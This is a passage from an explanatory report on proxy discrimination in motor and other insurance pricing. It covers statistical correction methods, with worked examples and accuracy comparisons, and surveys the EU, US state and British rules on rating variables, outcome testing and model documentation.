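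The gap by residence shows only that insurers charge more in Naples. Rondina and colleagues point out that Milan had more road accidents than Naples in 2022 and a higher death rate from them. This isn't enough to tell whether the higher price is justified, because claims costs also depend on the number of insured cars, repair costs and injury payouts. Testing for proxying would require claims data broken down by city and birthplace.

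Rondina and colleagues suggest that marital status, education and employment may act as proxies for age. Age alone can't explain those gaps, because both drivers in each pair gave the same age. The insurers may have found that these characteristics predict claims even among people of the same age, or may have set prices partly by what they expected customers to accept, and quotes alone can't show which.

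## Pricing methods that correct for proxy discrimination

An insurer that finds proxy discrimination in its prices can change the data before fitting the model, change how it trains the model, or adjust the finished prices. These methods use different definitions of fairness. Several aim for demographic parity, which prices can satisfy while still discriminating by proxy.

### Coarser tariff classes and transfers

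The simplest correction is to merge postcodes or occupations until the resulting classes have similar mixes of protected groups. This reduces "risk adequacy", meaning that premiums move away from individual risk prices. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) analyse this loss in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*. They split a tariff into three decisions: which policyholders share a class, how to combine their individual risk prices into a class price, and which classes pay a surcharge to fund a rebate for others.

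Suppose three occupations are equally common, and everyone in an occupation has the same expected cost.

| Occupation | Expected cost | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | 300 | 20% |
| Courier | 320 | 60% |
| Dentist | 500 | 40% |

If the insurer merges bakers and couriers at a price of 310, group 1 makes up 40% of both remaining classes. Knowing a customer's class then doesn't help predict their group, and nobody's price is wrong by more than 10. Merging couriers and dentists instead would misprice both by 90, and group 1 would make up 20% of one class and 50% of the other.

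Hansen and colleagues prove that perfect risk adequacy requires some minimum difference in group mix between classes. The insurer reaches this minimum by giving each level of risk price its own class. It can therefore merge postcodes with the same expected cost without mispricing anyone, but reducing the difference further would misprice someone. Hansen and colleagues treat the risk prices as known, but an insurer has only noisy estimates for small postcodes and can't be sure which ones have the same expected cost.

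Merging also moves money between groups. In the example, group 1 pays 3.33 less on average and group 0 pays 2.22 more, because couriers' premiums fall and bakers' premiums rise. The insurer can't undo this with a surcharge on one class and a rebate for the other, since both classes now have the same group mix. Hansen and colleagues show that the effect and cost of such transfers depend on how the groups are spread across classes.

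### Adjusting the variables or the claims

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* includes two other corrections that act on the data. One of them, the "orthogonal" model, regresses each permitted variable on the protected characteristic and replaces the variable with the residual, the part that the characteristic doesn't predict.

In the earlier two-postcode example, 89% of group 1 and 18% of group 0 live in North. The one-hot code for North, normally 1, becomes 0.11 for a resident in group 1 and 0.82 for a resident in group 0. A linear model then charges them 451 and 522 respectively. The method brings both groups' average price to 440 by charging neighbours different prices because of their group, which is direct discrimination. The insurer can't calculate a new customer's residuals without knowing their sex, although the paper describes its prices as gender-free at the point of sale.

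The synthetic control model instead changes the claims data, replacing each person's claims cost with the average of the actual cost and an estimate based on similar people of the opposite sex. If the estimates are accurate, the expected adjusted cost for each profile is halfway between the expected costs for men and women with that profile. This is the discrimination-free price with a weight of one half for each sex.

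### Training against an adversary

Insurers often price location and vehicles in two steps. They fit a model without these variables, use outside data to predict its errors, and turn the predictions into a risk score for each area and each car. The final model uses the scores as ordinary variables. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, argue that this approach sacrifices more accuracy than necessary to make prices fair. Suppose an area's score reflects both its traffic and who lives there. A final GLM can only scale the whole score up or down, so reducing the effect of who lives there also reduces the effect of traffic.

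They therefore train everything together. One neural network turns geographic data into a short vector, another does the same for vehicle data, and a third calculates the price. An adversary, made up of two further networks f and g, looks for any relationship between the price ŷ and the protected characteristic D. The objective is

$$\min_{\text{pricing networks}}\;\max_{f,\,g}\;\Big\{\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,E\big[f(\hat y)\,g(D)\big]\Big\}$$

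The software standardises the outputs of f and g, so the expectation is a correlation. Its maximum over all functions f and g is zero only if price and group are independent, which is demographic parity. For each batch of policies, the adversary takes several steps to increase the correlation, and the pricing networks take one step to reduce the total loss. The adversary receives only the price, but training against it also changes the area and vehicle vectors. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

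In a simulation where sex influenced the choice of car but not the claims, joint training was more accurate than the two-step method at every level of fairness. The car score in the two-step method depended on sex to the same degree at every value of λ.

Grari and colleagues also used data on 100,000 motor liability policies to predict whether policyholders would claim, with sex as the protected characteristic. Accuracy fell as fairness increased for every method, but joint training was again more accurate at each level of fairness. This provides little evidence about postcodes, because the only geographic variable was population density.

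The method also allows for equalised odds, which requires equal price distributions across protected groups among people with the same claims outcome. In motor insurance, most policyholders have no claims in a given year, so this is nearly as strict as demographic parity. Neither equalised odds nor demographic parity rules out proxy discrimination.

### Computing the discrimination-free price

The discrimination-free price targets proxying itself. An insurer can calculate it in four steps:

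1. Fit a model of claims cost that includes the protected characteristic, or a separate model for each group.
2. Predict every policyholder's cost once for each group, whichever group the person belongs to.
3. Average these predictions with the same weights for everyone, usually each group's share of the portfolio.
4. Adjust the prices so that total premiums cover total claims.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) point out in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* that the averaging itself doesn't require knowing anyone's group, so the insurer can quote a new customer a price without asking for it.

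The calculation is especially easy in a GLM with a log link and no interactions with the protected characteristic. The insurer fits the model with ethnicity, removes the ethnicity factor and changes the base rate. Each postcode keeps the factor it had when ethnicity was in the model.

The last step matters when one group is more common where the cost difference between groups is largest. Suppose the groups cost 400 and 800 in North and 300 and 400 in South, with the same population shares as before. The average cost per policy is 515, but the discrimination-free prices raise only 462.50. The insurer can make up the shortfall in several ways.

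| Price | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 720 | 310 | 410 |
| Discrimination-free, before adjustment | 580 | 345 | 235 |
| Add 52.50 to every price | 632.50 | 397.50 | 235 |
| Multiply every price by 1.114 | 646 | 384 | 262 |
| Raise group 1's weight from 45% to 66% | 664 | 366 | 298 |

All three adjustments raise the same total, but the difference between postcodes varies by more than 60 depending on the adjustment. Multiplication suits a tariff built from factors, while adding a flat amount leaves that difference unchanged.

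### Postcodes with almost no one from a group

Where a group is absent from a postcode, the result of step 2 depends on how the model extrapolates.

Suppose claim frequency averages 0.10 in group 0 and 0.12 in group 1. A postcode has 1,000 policy-years, all from group 0, and a raw frequency of 0.14. With k at 250, its own experience gets a weight of 0.8, so the estimate for group 0 is 0.132. The estimate for group 1 could be either of these:

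- **Separate models for each group:** The model for group 1 has no data from this postcode, so it predicts the group's average of 0.12. The discrimination-free price, with weights of 55% and 45%, is 0.127.
- **One model with a common group factor:** Group 1 claims 20% more than group 0 everywhere, so the estimate is 0.158 and the price is 0.144.

The second price is 14% higher. With separate models, group 1 appears safer than group 0 in this postcode only because nobody from group 1 has lived there, so the common factor is probably the better starting point. A random effect for each combination of postcode and group would let the difference between the groups vary by postcode where the data support it.

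Shrinkage can also make the correction remove too much. When each postcode has little data, the ethnicity coefficient can absorb real differences in risk between postcodes, as the age coefficient did in the earlier example of quiet and busy postcodes. Averaging over ethnicity would then remove those differences from the price. As in that example, adding each postcode's group mix to the model helps, but the insurer must then keep that variable from influencing the final price.

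### Working with privatised group labels

Zhang and colleagues propose that a trusted third party hold group labels that contain deliberate errors to protect privacy. With two groups, each label is correct with probability π and otherwise names the other group. Nobody can then be sure of an individual's group, but the third party can correct for the errors because they follow a known pattern.

The correction counts each record towards both groups' models. If π is 0.9, a record with the label "group 1" gets a weight of 1.125 in the model for group 1 and −0.125 in the model for group 0. The general weights are

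$$\frac{\pi}{2\pi-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\pi-1}{2\pi-1}$$

On average, each person then counts once towards their true group and not at all towards the other. For example, if π is 0.9 and people in two equally large groups cost 400 and 600 on average, people with the corresponding labels cost 420 and 580 on average. Dividing the difference of 160 by 2π − 1, which is 0.8, recovers the true difference of 200. This division also multiplies random error by 1.25 when π is 0.9 and by 2.5 when π is 0.7.

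If π is unknown, the third party can estimate it from a type of customer whose group is certain, since π is the share of correct labels among such customers. Underestimating π does more harm than overestimating it. If the true value is 0.7, an estimate 10% too low would turn the difference of 200 into 308, and one 10% too high would turn it into 148. In tests on 1,338 American health insurance records, with sex as the protected characteristic, the estimates of π were always too low.

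In these tests and a simulation with 5,000 policyholders, prediction error rose as the labels became noisier. In the simulation, the increase was fairly small when π fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and larger when it fell from 0.8 to 0.7. Neither the tests nor the simulation included a variable like postcode. In a postcode with 20 policyholders, all from group 0, a π of 0.9 would produce two false group 1 labels on average, which would make the lack of real group 1 data harder to see.

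The correction also assumes that label errors are unrelated to the rating variables and claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels inferred from outside data could be another source of noise, but BIFSG's errors depend on where people live. Applying the correction to BIFSG labels could leave a bias in the postcode effects that the insurer wants to fix.

### Equalising price distributions

Another adjustment made after fitting matches prices by rank within each group. Suppose the 30th percentile of best-estimate prices is 500 in group 1 and 350 in group 0. If group 1 makes up 45% of the portfolio, a person at the 30th percentile of either group pays 0.45 × 500 + 0.55 × 350 = 417.50. Repeating this at every percentile gives both groups the same distribution of prices, which statisticians call a barycentre.

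The calculation uses each person's predicted cost for their own group only, so it avoids extrapolating to groups absent from a postcode. But it sets the price using the person's group, which is direct discrimination.

Côté and colleagues therefore also define a "hyperaware" premium, the most accurate approximation of the equalised prices that doesn't discriminate directly. If accuracy is measured by squared error, this premium is the average equalised price among people with the same permitted variables. That average depends on the mix of groups among those people, so the premium again uses permitted variables as proxies for group membership, this time to promote parity between groups.

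### Discrimination-insensitive prices

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, define a fair premium as one that doesn't respond to small changes in the protected characteristic. They keep the premium formula but replace the real probabilities with the closest ones, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that make the premium's sensitivity to that characteristic zero. A further condition keeps the expected claims cost the same for each set of permitted variables, to prevent cross-subsidies.

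That condition keeps the unaware pure premium unchanged, including its proxying, and only an extra charge for the risk of large losses can change. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research.

The paper tests the method on a simulated motor portfolio of 500,000 policies, with a premium equal to the expected cost plus 0.2 times the average of the worst 10% of losses. Correcting for sex and marital status together reduced total sensitivity from 3.07 to zero. Correcting for sex alone, however, raised the sensitivity to marital status from 1.39 to 1.65. The paper reports how far the probabilities had to move, but not the loss of predictive accuracy.

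The result also depends on how the insurer encodes the protected characteristic. The method changes each person's numerical code by a small percentage, so people with a code of 0, such as single people in the simulation, contribute nothing to the sensitivity. Numbering the categories differently could change the prices.

### The cost in accuracy

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* uses XGBoost to compare several corrections on 100,000 motor policies, with sex as the protected characteristic. The ratio is one sex's average price divided by the other's, so 1 means the averages are equal. Local sensitivity measures how sharply prices differ between similar policyholders, and lower is better.

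| Price | Root mean squared error | Ratio of average prices | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 459.10 | 0.743 | 1,398 |
| Unaware | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1,400 |
| Orthogonal | 465.78 | 0.946 | 1,391 |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 0.886 | 1,316 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1,363 |
| Equalised distributions | 461.32 | 0.889 | 1,368 |
| Multi-objective combination | 462.71 | 0.936 | 1,272 |

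The last row comes from a neural network that combines the orthogonal and synthetic control prices. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 random versions of this network, then mixes and mutates the better ones for up to 25 generations. It scores them on accuracy, parity between groups, similar treatment of similar people, and an estimate of whether a person's price would change with their sex. The surviving versions form a Pareto front, on which no version can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. The insurer picks one by weighting the four measures. The study gave the first three 30% each and the last 10%.

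The combination is a reasonable compromise between these measures, but none of them measures proxy discrimination. Like the orthogonal model, the combination also requires data on each customer's sex.

Even the least accurate correction has an error only 1.5% above that of the best estimate, but prices may still have changed considerably. Most of the error comes from the randomness of claims, so moving prices away from expected cost by a typical 30 per policy would raise an error of 460 by only about 0.2%.

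Some of the differences must also come from chance or imperfect fitting. In theory, no price based only on permitted variables can have a lower expected squared error than the unaware price, yet the discrimination-free price has a lower measured error. The equalised prices should have a ratio close to 1, but their ratio is 0.889. The paper attributes this to the model's reliance on proxies, but matching percentiles should equalise the distributions whatever the model relies on. A possible cause is that claim frequency and severity were matched separately, which wouldn't equalise their product.

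### Who pays, and who leaves

Every correction raises some people's prices to lower others'. In the same motor data, several corrections set young women's prices above their best-estimate cost and young men's below. The paper suggests that the many older women in the portfolio raised the average risk for women, which pushed up younger women's prices.

A defender of risk-based pricing can object that correcting for proxy discrimination makes low-risk customers pay for other people's claims. Côté and colleagues accept that aligning prices between groups deliberately creates cross-subsidies when the groups' risks differ. The discrimination-free price also increases cross-subsidies in the original two-postcode example, where the typical distance from the best-estimate price rises from 71 to 99.

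One reply is that the unaware price already contains cross-subsidies that vary by neighbourhood. Under that price, members of group 0 in North pay 160 more than their cost, while those in South pay only 20 more. Under the discrimination-free price, every member of group 0 pays 90 more than their cost and every member of group 1 pays 110 less, wherever they live. This is fairer if the aim is to stop people paying for their neighbours' ethnicity, but it won't persuade someone who objects to any subsidy between groups.

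Adverse selection is the more practical objection. If competitors with unaware prices draw so many South customers away from the insurer that only a quarter of its policyholders live there, it collects 465 per policy and pays out 500. Raising all prices to close the gap would drive away more of South's residents.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* looked for signs of this by checking the claims of policyholders whose prices would fall most under each correction. Corrected GLMs tended to lower prices for low-risk customers, while corrected XGBoost models tended to lower them for high-risk ones. Whether those high-risk customers would be unprofitable depends on how their claims compare with their new prices.

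Even if a rule bound every insurer, each would still have an incentive to advertise only in South, where each policy earns more than it costs. Ireland's private health insurers face a similar incentive because they must charge everyone on a plan the same premium regardless of health. A risk equalisation scheme compensates insurers whose customers cost more. A similar scheme could support discrimination-free motor prices, but it would have to measure each insurer's mix of risks consistently.

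The financial risk also depends on how much proxying there is to remove. In the multinational insurer's motor portfolio that Lindholm and colleagues tested, unaware prices were close to prices without proxying, so a correction would have changed prices little overall. An insurer with thousands of postcodes in segregated cities could face much larger changes.

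## What regulators require of postcodes, occupations and pricing models

Whether an insurer has to correct its prices depends on where it sells and what it insures. Some laws ban or limit particular rating variables. Others concern the effect of prices on protected groups, or how insurers build and document their models. Several of the rules below affect the choice of how to encode a postcode, though none prescribes a method.

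### Bans and limits on rating variables

In the Test-Achats case of March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Unisex pricing became compulsory in December 2012. The ban covers sex itself, but the European Commission's guidelines let insurers keep variables correlated with sex, such as engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right.

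Insurers can therefore still use occupation, and it can still act as a proxy for sex in a model. In the earlier example of nursery workers and roofers, occupation had no effect on cost once sex was known, so it would presumably fail the Commission's condition. But an insurer can find this out only by including sex in a model. According to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, the ban has led many EU insurers not to collect customers' sex, so they lack the data to find or correct the proxying.

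In the United States, each state sets its own rules. Huang and Xin report in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that some states restrict or prohibit the use of education, occupation or credit-based scores in car insurance because of their effect on minority and low-income groups. For example, a 2017 New York regulation stops car insurers from using education or occupation to place customers in rating tiers unless they can show that the resulting rates aren't unfairly discriminatory.

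A complete ban on using occupation makes its encoding irrelevant, but other variables can partly replace it. Suppose claims cost 500 for men and 400 for women, whatever their occupation or vehicle, and the insurer may use neither sex nor occupation. If men make up 80% of van drivers and 40% of car drivers, the modelled price will be 480 for vans and 440 for cars. The whole difference of 40 comes from using vehicle type as a proxy for sex.

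California limits how much weight each rating factor can have in car insurance premiums. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires premiums to depend mainly on driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order of importance. Insurers may also use optional factors such as location, but regulations from 2006 require each of these to have less weight than driving experience. If an insurer's postcode factors have too much weight, it has to reduce the differences between them.

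Flattening shrinks real and proxy effects by the same proportion. In the two-postcode example, the unaware prices differ by 240, of which 100 reflects the risk of living in North and 140 reflects who lives there. Halving the difference leaves 50 of the first and 70 of the second. Once the limit applies, a more accurate encoding can change which postcodes have the highest factors, but it can't widen the spread of those factors.

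Ontario has instead limited the number of levels. Under guidance from 2005, its regulator allowed car insurers at most 55 territories in the province, with no more than ten in the Greater Toronto Area. With so few territories, a large insurer has enough data for one-hot encoding, and deciding which postcodes to merge is harder. Such a cap does little to reduce proxying if the merged areas have similar residents. In the earlier half-postcode example, merging the four areas back into two reduced the gap between the groups' average prices only from 190 to 170.

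### Colorado's law on outcomes

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* became law in July 2021. It prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models that include such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, religion, disability or several other characteristics. Its list of external data includes location and occupation.

Under the act, unfair discrimination includes cases that meet three conditions:

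1. The data or model is correlated with a protected characteristic.
2. Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

The third condition is the insurer's defence, but the act leaves it ambiguous. In the two-postcode example, the unaware prices meet the first two conditions. They equal the average claims cost in each postcode, so an insurer could argue that nothing exceeds the correlation with losses. A critic could reply that living in North accounts for only 100 of the 240 difference between the postcodes.

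The act exempts most commercial insurance, but it covers business owners' and general liability policies with annual premiums of up to $10,000, so it can apply to codes for types of small business. It also exempts traditional underwriting practices unless the insurer combines them with external data in a model. The act doesn't require insurers to ask customers for their race, and it gives them a reasonable time to fix a model that turns out to discriminate.

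The act leaves the details to the state's insurance commissioner, who must write rules for each type of insurance and consider their effect on insurers' solvency. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have a system for detecting and correcting unfair discrimination. It applied only to life insurers at first, but since 15 October 2025 it has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans, though not home insurance. Car and health insurers' first full compliance reports were due on 1 July 2026.

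The regulation is also narrower than the act because it requires insurers to look only for discrimination by race. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a proposed version would have added the act's other characteristics, but the final text left them out. For car insurers, the list of external data includes location and education but not occupation. The list isn't exhaustive, so occupation may still count as external data if an insurer uses it to supplement traditional factors.

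Colorado has no test in place, but its Division of Insurance published a draft for life insurance in September 2023. *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required insurers to infer each customer's ethnicity from name and address, then compare premiums between groups after controlling for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least 5% of the average premium rate would have triggered a second test, the comparison of coefficients with and without ethnicity in the model.

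The first step resembles conditional demographic parity and the second is a test for proxy discrimination, although *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out that the regulators name neither criterion. The second step was badly designed because any change in an external variable's coefficient made that variable unfairly discriminatory under the draft. Coefficients nearly always change a little when a modeller adds a variable, so a set of 1,000 postcode columns would almost certainly fail. The draft also gave insurers no chance to show that a variable predicts losses, which the act allows. The draft's list of external data left out location, so a version for car insurance would have to address postcodes for the first time.

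Colorado hasn't adopted that draft or any other test. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but told them to expect the requirement after that. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* describes a version reissued on 10 June 2026, which also covers car and health insurers and excuses insurers in each line of business from the requirement until the Division adopts testing rules for that line.

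The Division can impose civil penalties, order an insurer to stop a practice, or suspend or revoke its licence. An insurer that can't certify that it complies must file a plan for doing so. The Division can currently check with ease whether an insurer has the required policies and records, but it has no official standard for judging whether the insurer's postcode prices discriminate.

### New York's three-step assessment

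New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. It applies to underwriting and pricing by every insurer authorised in the state, whatever the type of insurance. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, set out the assessment that insurers should complete before they use external data or an AI system:

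1. Check whether it has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers in a protected group. If there is no initial evidence of one, the assessment can end.
2. If there is such evidence, look for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, change the model and start again.
3. If there is a reason, search for a less discriminatory method that would still reasonably meet the insurer's business needs. Adopt it if it exists, and otherwise repeat the search at least once a year.

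The insurer's result depends on which customers count as "similarly situated". In the two-postcode example, everyone in North pays 560 and everyone in South pays 320, whatever their group. If customers are similarly situated only when they live in the same postcode, the insurer passes at the first step. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* states more generally that when the comparison controls for every rating variable, conditional demographic parity amounts to leaving out the protected characteristic. If the comparison ignores postcode, group 1 pays 533 on average and group 0 pays 364, and the insurer has to explain the difference.

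The third step could apply to the choice of encoding. If two encodings of postcode predict claims about equally well, but prices based on one differ less between ethnic groups, the insurer would have to consider whether that encoding meets its needs. The discrimination-free price is another alternative to consider, since it narrows the gap between the groups in this example. The letter doesn't state how much accuracy an insurer must give up.

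The New York guidance sets no statistical threshold either. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) lists measures insurers may use, including ratios of outcomes between groups, standardised differences in averages and tests of significance. Insurers needn't collect new personal data, and need test only for characteristics they already have data on or can reasonably infer. The January 2024 draft would have required them to show that external data do not act as a proxy for a protected group. In the final version, they must check whether the data correlate with membership of a protected group and, if so, consider whether they have a legitimate business need for the data.

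A postcode may not count as external data in New York, because the definition covers data that supplement or stand in for traditional underwriting, and car insurers have traditionally used the customer's address. Census or shopping data that an insurer attaches to the postcode fit the definition much better. A spatial embedding built from such data could therefore need an assessment that a plain postcode factor does not, unless the model as a whole counts as an AI system.

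### Indirect discrimination in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies the same test to algorithms as to any other practice. A business discriminates indirectly, whether or not it intends to, if it applies a practice to everyone that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and it can't show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

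A customer who challenged a postcode price would first have to show the disadvantage. Evidence such as the Citizens Advice mystery-shopping quotes might help. The insurer would then have to justify the practice. Matching premiums to risk is a plausible aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether the practice is a proportionate way to achieve it. The insurer would need claims data showing that the price difference between postcodes reflects risk, and the customer could argue that another pricing method would achieve the same aim with less harm.

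The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, has applied its Consumer Duty to products on sale since July 2023. The duty requires prices to be reasonable compared with the benefits customers receive, and firms must monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes. It doesn't require equal prices, so a premium that closely follows expected claims may offer fair value to each customer and still raise a question under the Equality Act.

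### Rules on models in the United States and Europe

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. It applies only where a state adopts it, and 13 jurisdictions had done so by July 2024. Alvarez and colleagues explain that it relies on existing state laws. The bulletin requires insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems and lists the documents that an examiner may request.

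The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for risk assessment and pricing of individuals "in the case of life and health insurance" (quoted in Burning Cost, 2026, a blog on insurance pricing). Motor and home pricing are not on the list. A life insurer's pricing model could therefore be high-risk when a motor insurer's model with the same occupation embedding is not.

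The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that an amending regulation adopted in May 2026 postponed the start of these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late. A system that meets those standards is presumed to comply with the law, but only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

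Another open question is which life and health models count as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* (Lehtmets, 2026), the draft also covers how the rules treat motor and home insurance and AI systems already in service. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

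The Actuarial Association of Europe worries that the draft guidelines could cover methods actuaries have used for decades. According to Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, the association wants the Commission to confirm that GLMs, mortality tables and similar transparent methods are not AI systems, and to base classification on how autonomously a system operates. It also wants an actuary's formal approval of a model to count as human oversight.

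If the Commission agreed, a life insurer would have a regulatory reason to prefer a GLM to a neural network. Combined methods would still be hard to classify. Blier-Wong and colleagues, for example, feed spatial embeddings from a neural network into a GLM, so the final formula is transparent but the embeddings it uses as rating variables are not.

The most relevant document for motor and home pricing in the EU is the *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). It is addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing insurance law. It introduces no new rules, as DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) confirms. EIOPA's announcement (2025) lists data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cyber security, explainability and human oversight among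 its subjects. The opinion calls for stronger measures where the risks are greater.

The opinion may also influence insurers outside the EU. In another post, Burning Cost (2026) argues that British pricing teams shouldn't ignore it, because many belong to groups that include EU companies and will apply one standard throughout. Burning Cost also considers the opinion's documentation template the closest any regulator has come to a worked example for non-life pricing models.

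### Documenting an encoding and explaining a postcode vector

Colorado's regulation requires insurers to keep an up-to-date, version-controlled inventory of external data and the models that use them, with a detailed description of each, its purpose and its outputs. For car insurers, external data include risk scores derived from location, whether the insurer or someone else produces them. A set of codes or vectors representing postcodes could well count as external data, and would then need its own entry. Insurers must also explain material changes and monitor for drift, a gradual decline in how well a model fits new data. New York expects similar records.

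Neither state mentions encoding, so the table applies their general requirements to the methods in earlier sections.

| Encoding of postcode | What the insurer should record | What it can tell a customer |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot columns in a GLM | The base level and any merged postcodes | The factor for the postcode |
| Target codes or a random effect | Years of claims, the average used for shrinkage, the amount of shrinkage, and the code for new postcodes | The factor, and how much of it comes from local claims |
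| Census-based vector | Source and date of the data, and the network that compresses them | Which kinds of data describe the area, but not easily which one raised the price |
| Learned embedding | Training data, penalty, treatment of new postcodes, and the saved version of the whole network | How the price would change with a different postcode |

Changes between versions of a learned embedding are awkward to track. Two training runs can produce quite different vectors but almost the same prices, so comparing prices for a fixed set of customers and postcodes is more informative than comparing vectors. A random effect is easier to track because it gives one number per postcode with a constant meaning.

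Explaining the price is harder than recording the method. New York expects insurers to be able to explain a logical relationship between each variable and the customer's risk. A single coordinate of a learned vector has no fixed meaning, so it has no such relationship to explain. An insurer can calculate how much a customer's price would fall in another postcode, but this doesn't explain why it would fall. In a flexible network, the size of the change also differs between customers in the same postcode.

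In New York, an insurer that makes an adverse decision should tell the customer the specific reasons, the source of the information and how to request the data behind the decision. In Colorado, the explanation must help the customer take meaningful action. Customers can correct a wrong address or occupation, but can do little about a high score for their area except move. An insurer that buys the score from a vendor remains responsible for it, and in New York can't use the secrecy of the vendor's method as a reason not to explain a decision.

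A practical answer is to estimate the effect of location in a separate model and pass a single factor per postcode to the main tariff, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's text recommends for other reasons. The tariff then leaves out interactions between postcode and the other variables, but the insurer can list every postcode's effect, check the list against claims and show it to a regulator.

### The dispute over inputs and outcomes

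The first objection to outcome tests is that equal average prices can cause cross-subsidies and adverse selection. Huang and Xin add that demographic parity is difficult to apply where insurers' customers differ widely.

Another objection is that fairness tests could discourage good modelling. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* cites research in which firms that expect parity requirements invest less in accuracy where better models would matter most. Insurers would also often have to rely on inferred ethnicity, which is a poor basis for judging postcode prices.

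Colorado and New York both accept a price difference that the insurer can justify. The argument about cost is strong against a requirement of equal average prices, but neither state has one. The objections about data and uncertainty are harder to answer. An insurer in New York can't know in advance how large a gap is acceptable. Colorado's draft did set a threshold, but nearly any variable that reached the draft's second step would have failed.

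Consumer groups support limits on inputs but consider them insufficient. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) criticised pricing by credit history, education and occupation, and backed the bill because it also covered indirect discrimination. J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America (2021), a former Texas insurance commissioner, saw the bill as a chance to remove systemic bias from car insurance as well as stop the use of harmful factors. Consumer Reports (2024) discussed a proactive duty to look for and use less discriminatory algorithms in its comments on New York's draft.

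The van example supports Huang and Xin's argument, because a model barred from using one proxy can still use another. They therefore see regulators moving from banning listed variables towards examining a model's effects.

Input bans are easier to enforce, though, because a supervisor can check the list of rating variables as soon as a ban takes effect. Colorado's outcome rule has been law for more than five years and still has no test. Regulators can combine the two approaches, but if a ban leads insurers to stop collecting a protected characteristic, the outcome test becomes harder to carry out.

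*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* cites work showing that a fair model of claims costs doesn't guarantee fair prices, because insurers adjust premiums to what customers will accept and customers respond by switching insurers. A regulator that checked only the encoding and the cost model could therefore miss discrimination that enters afterwards. To find it, the regulator would have to test the premiums customers are quoted.
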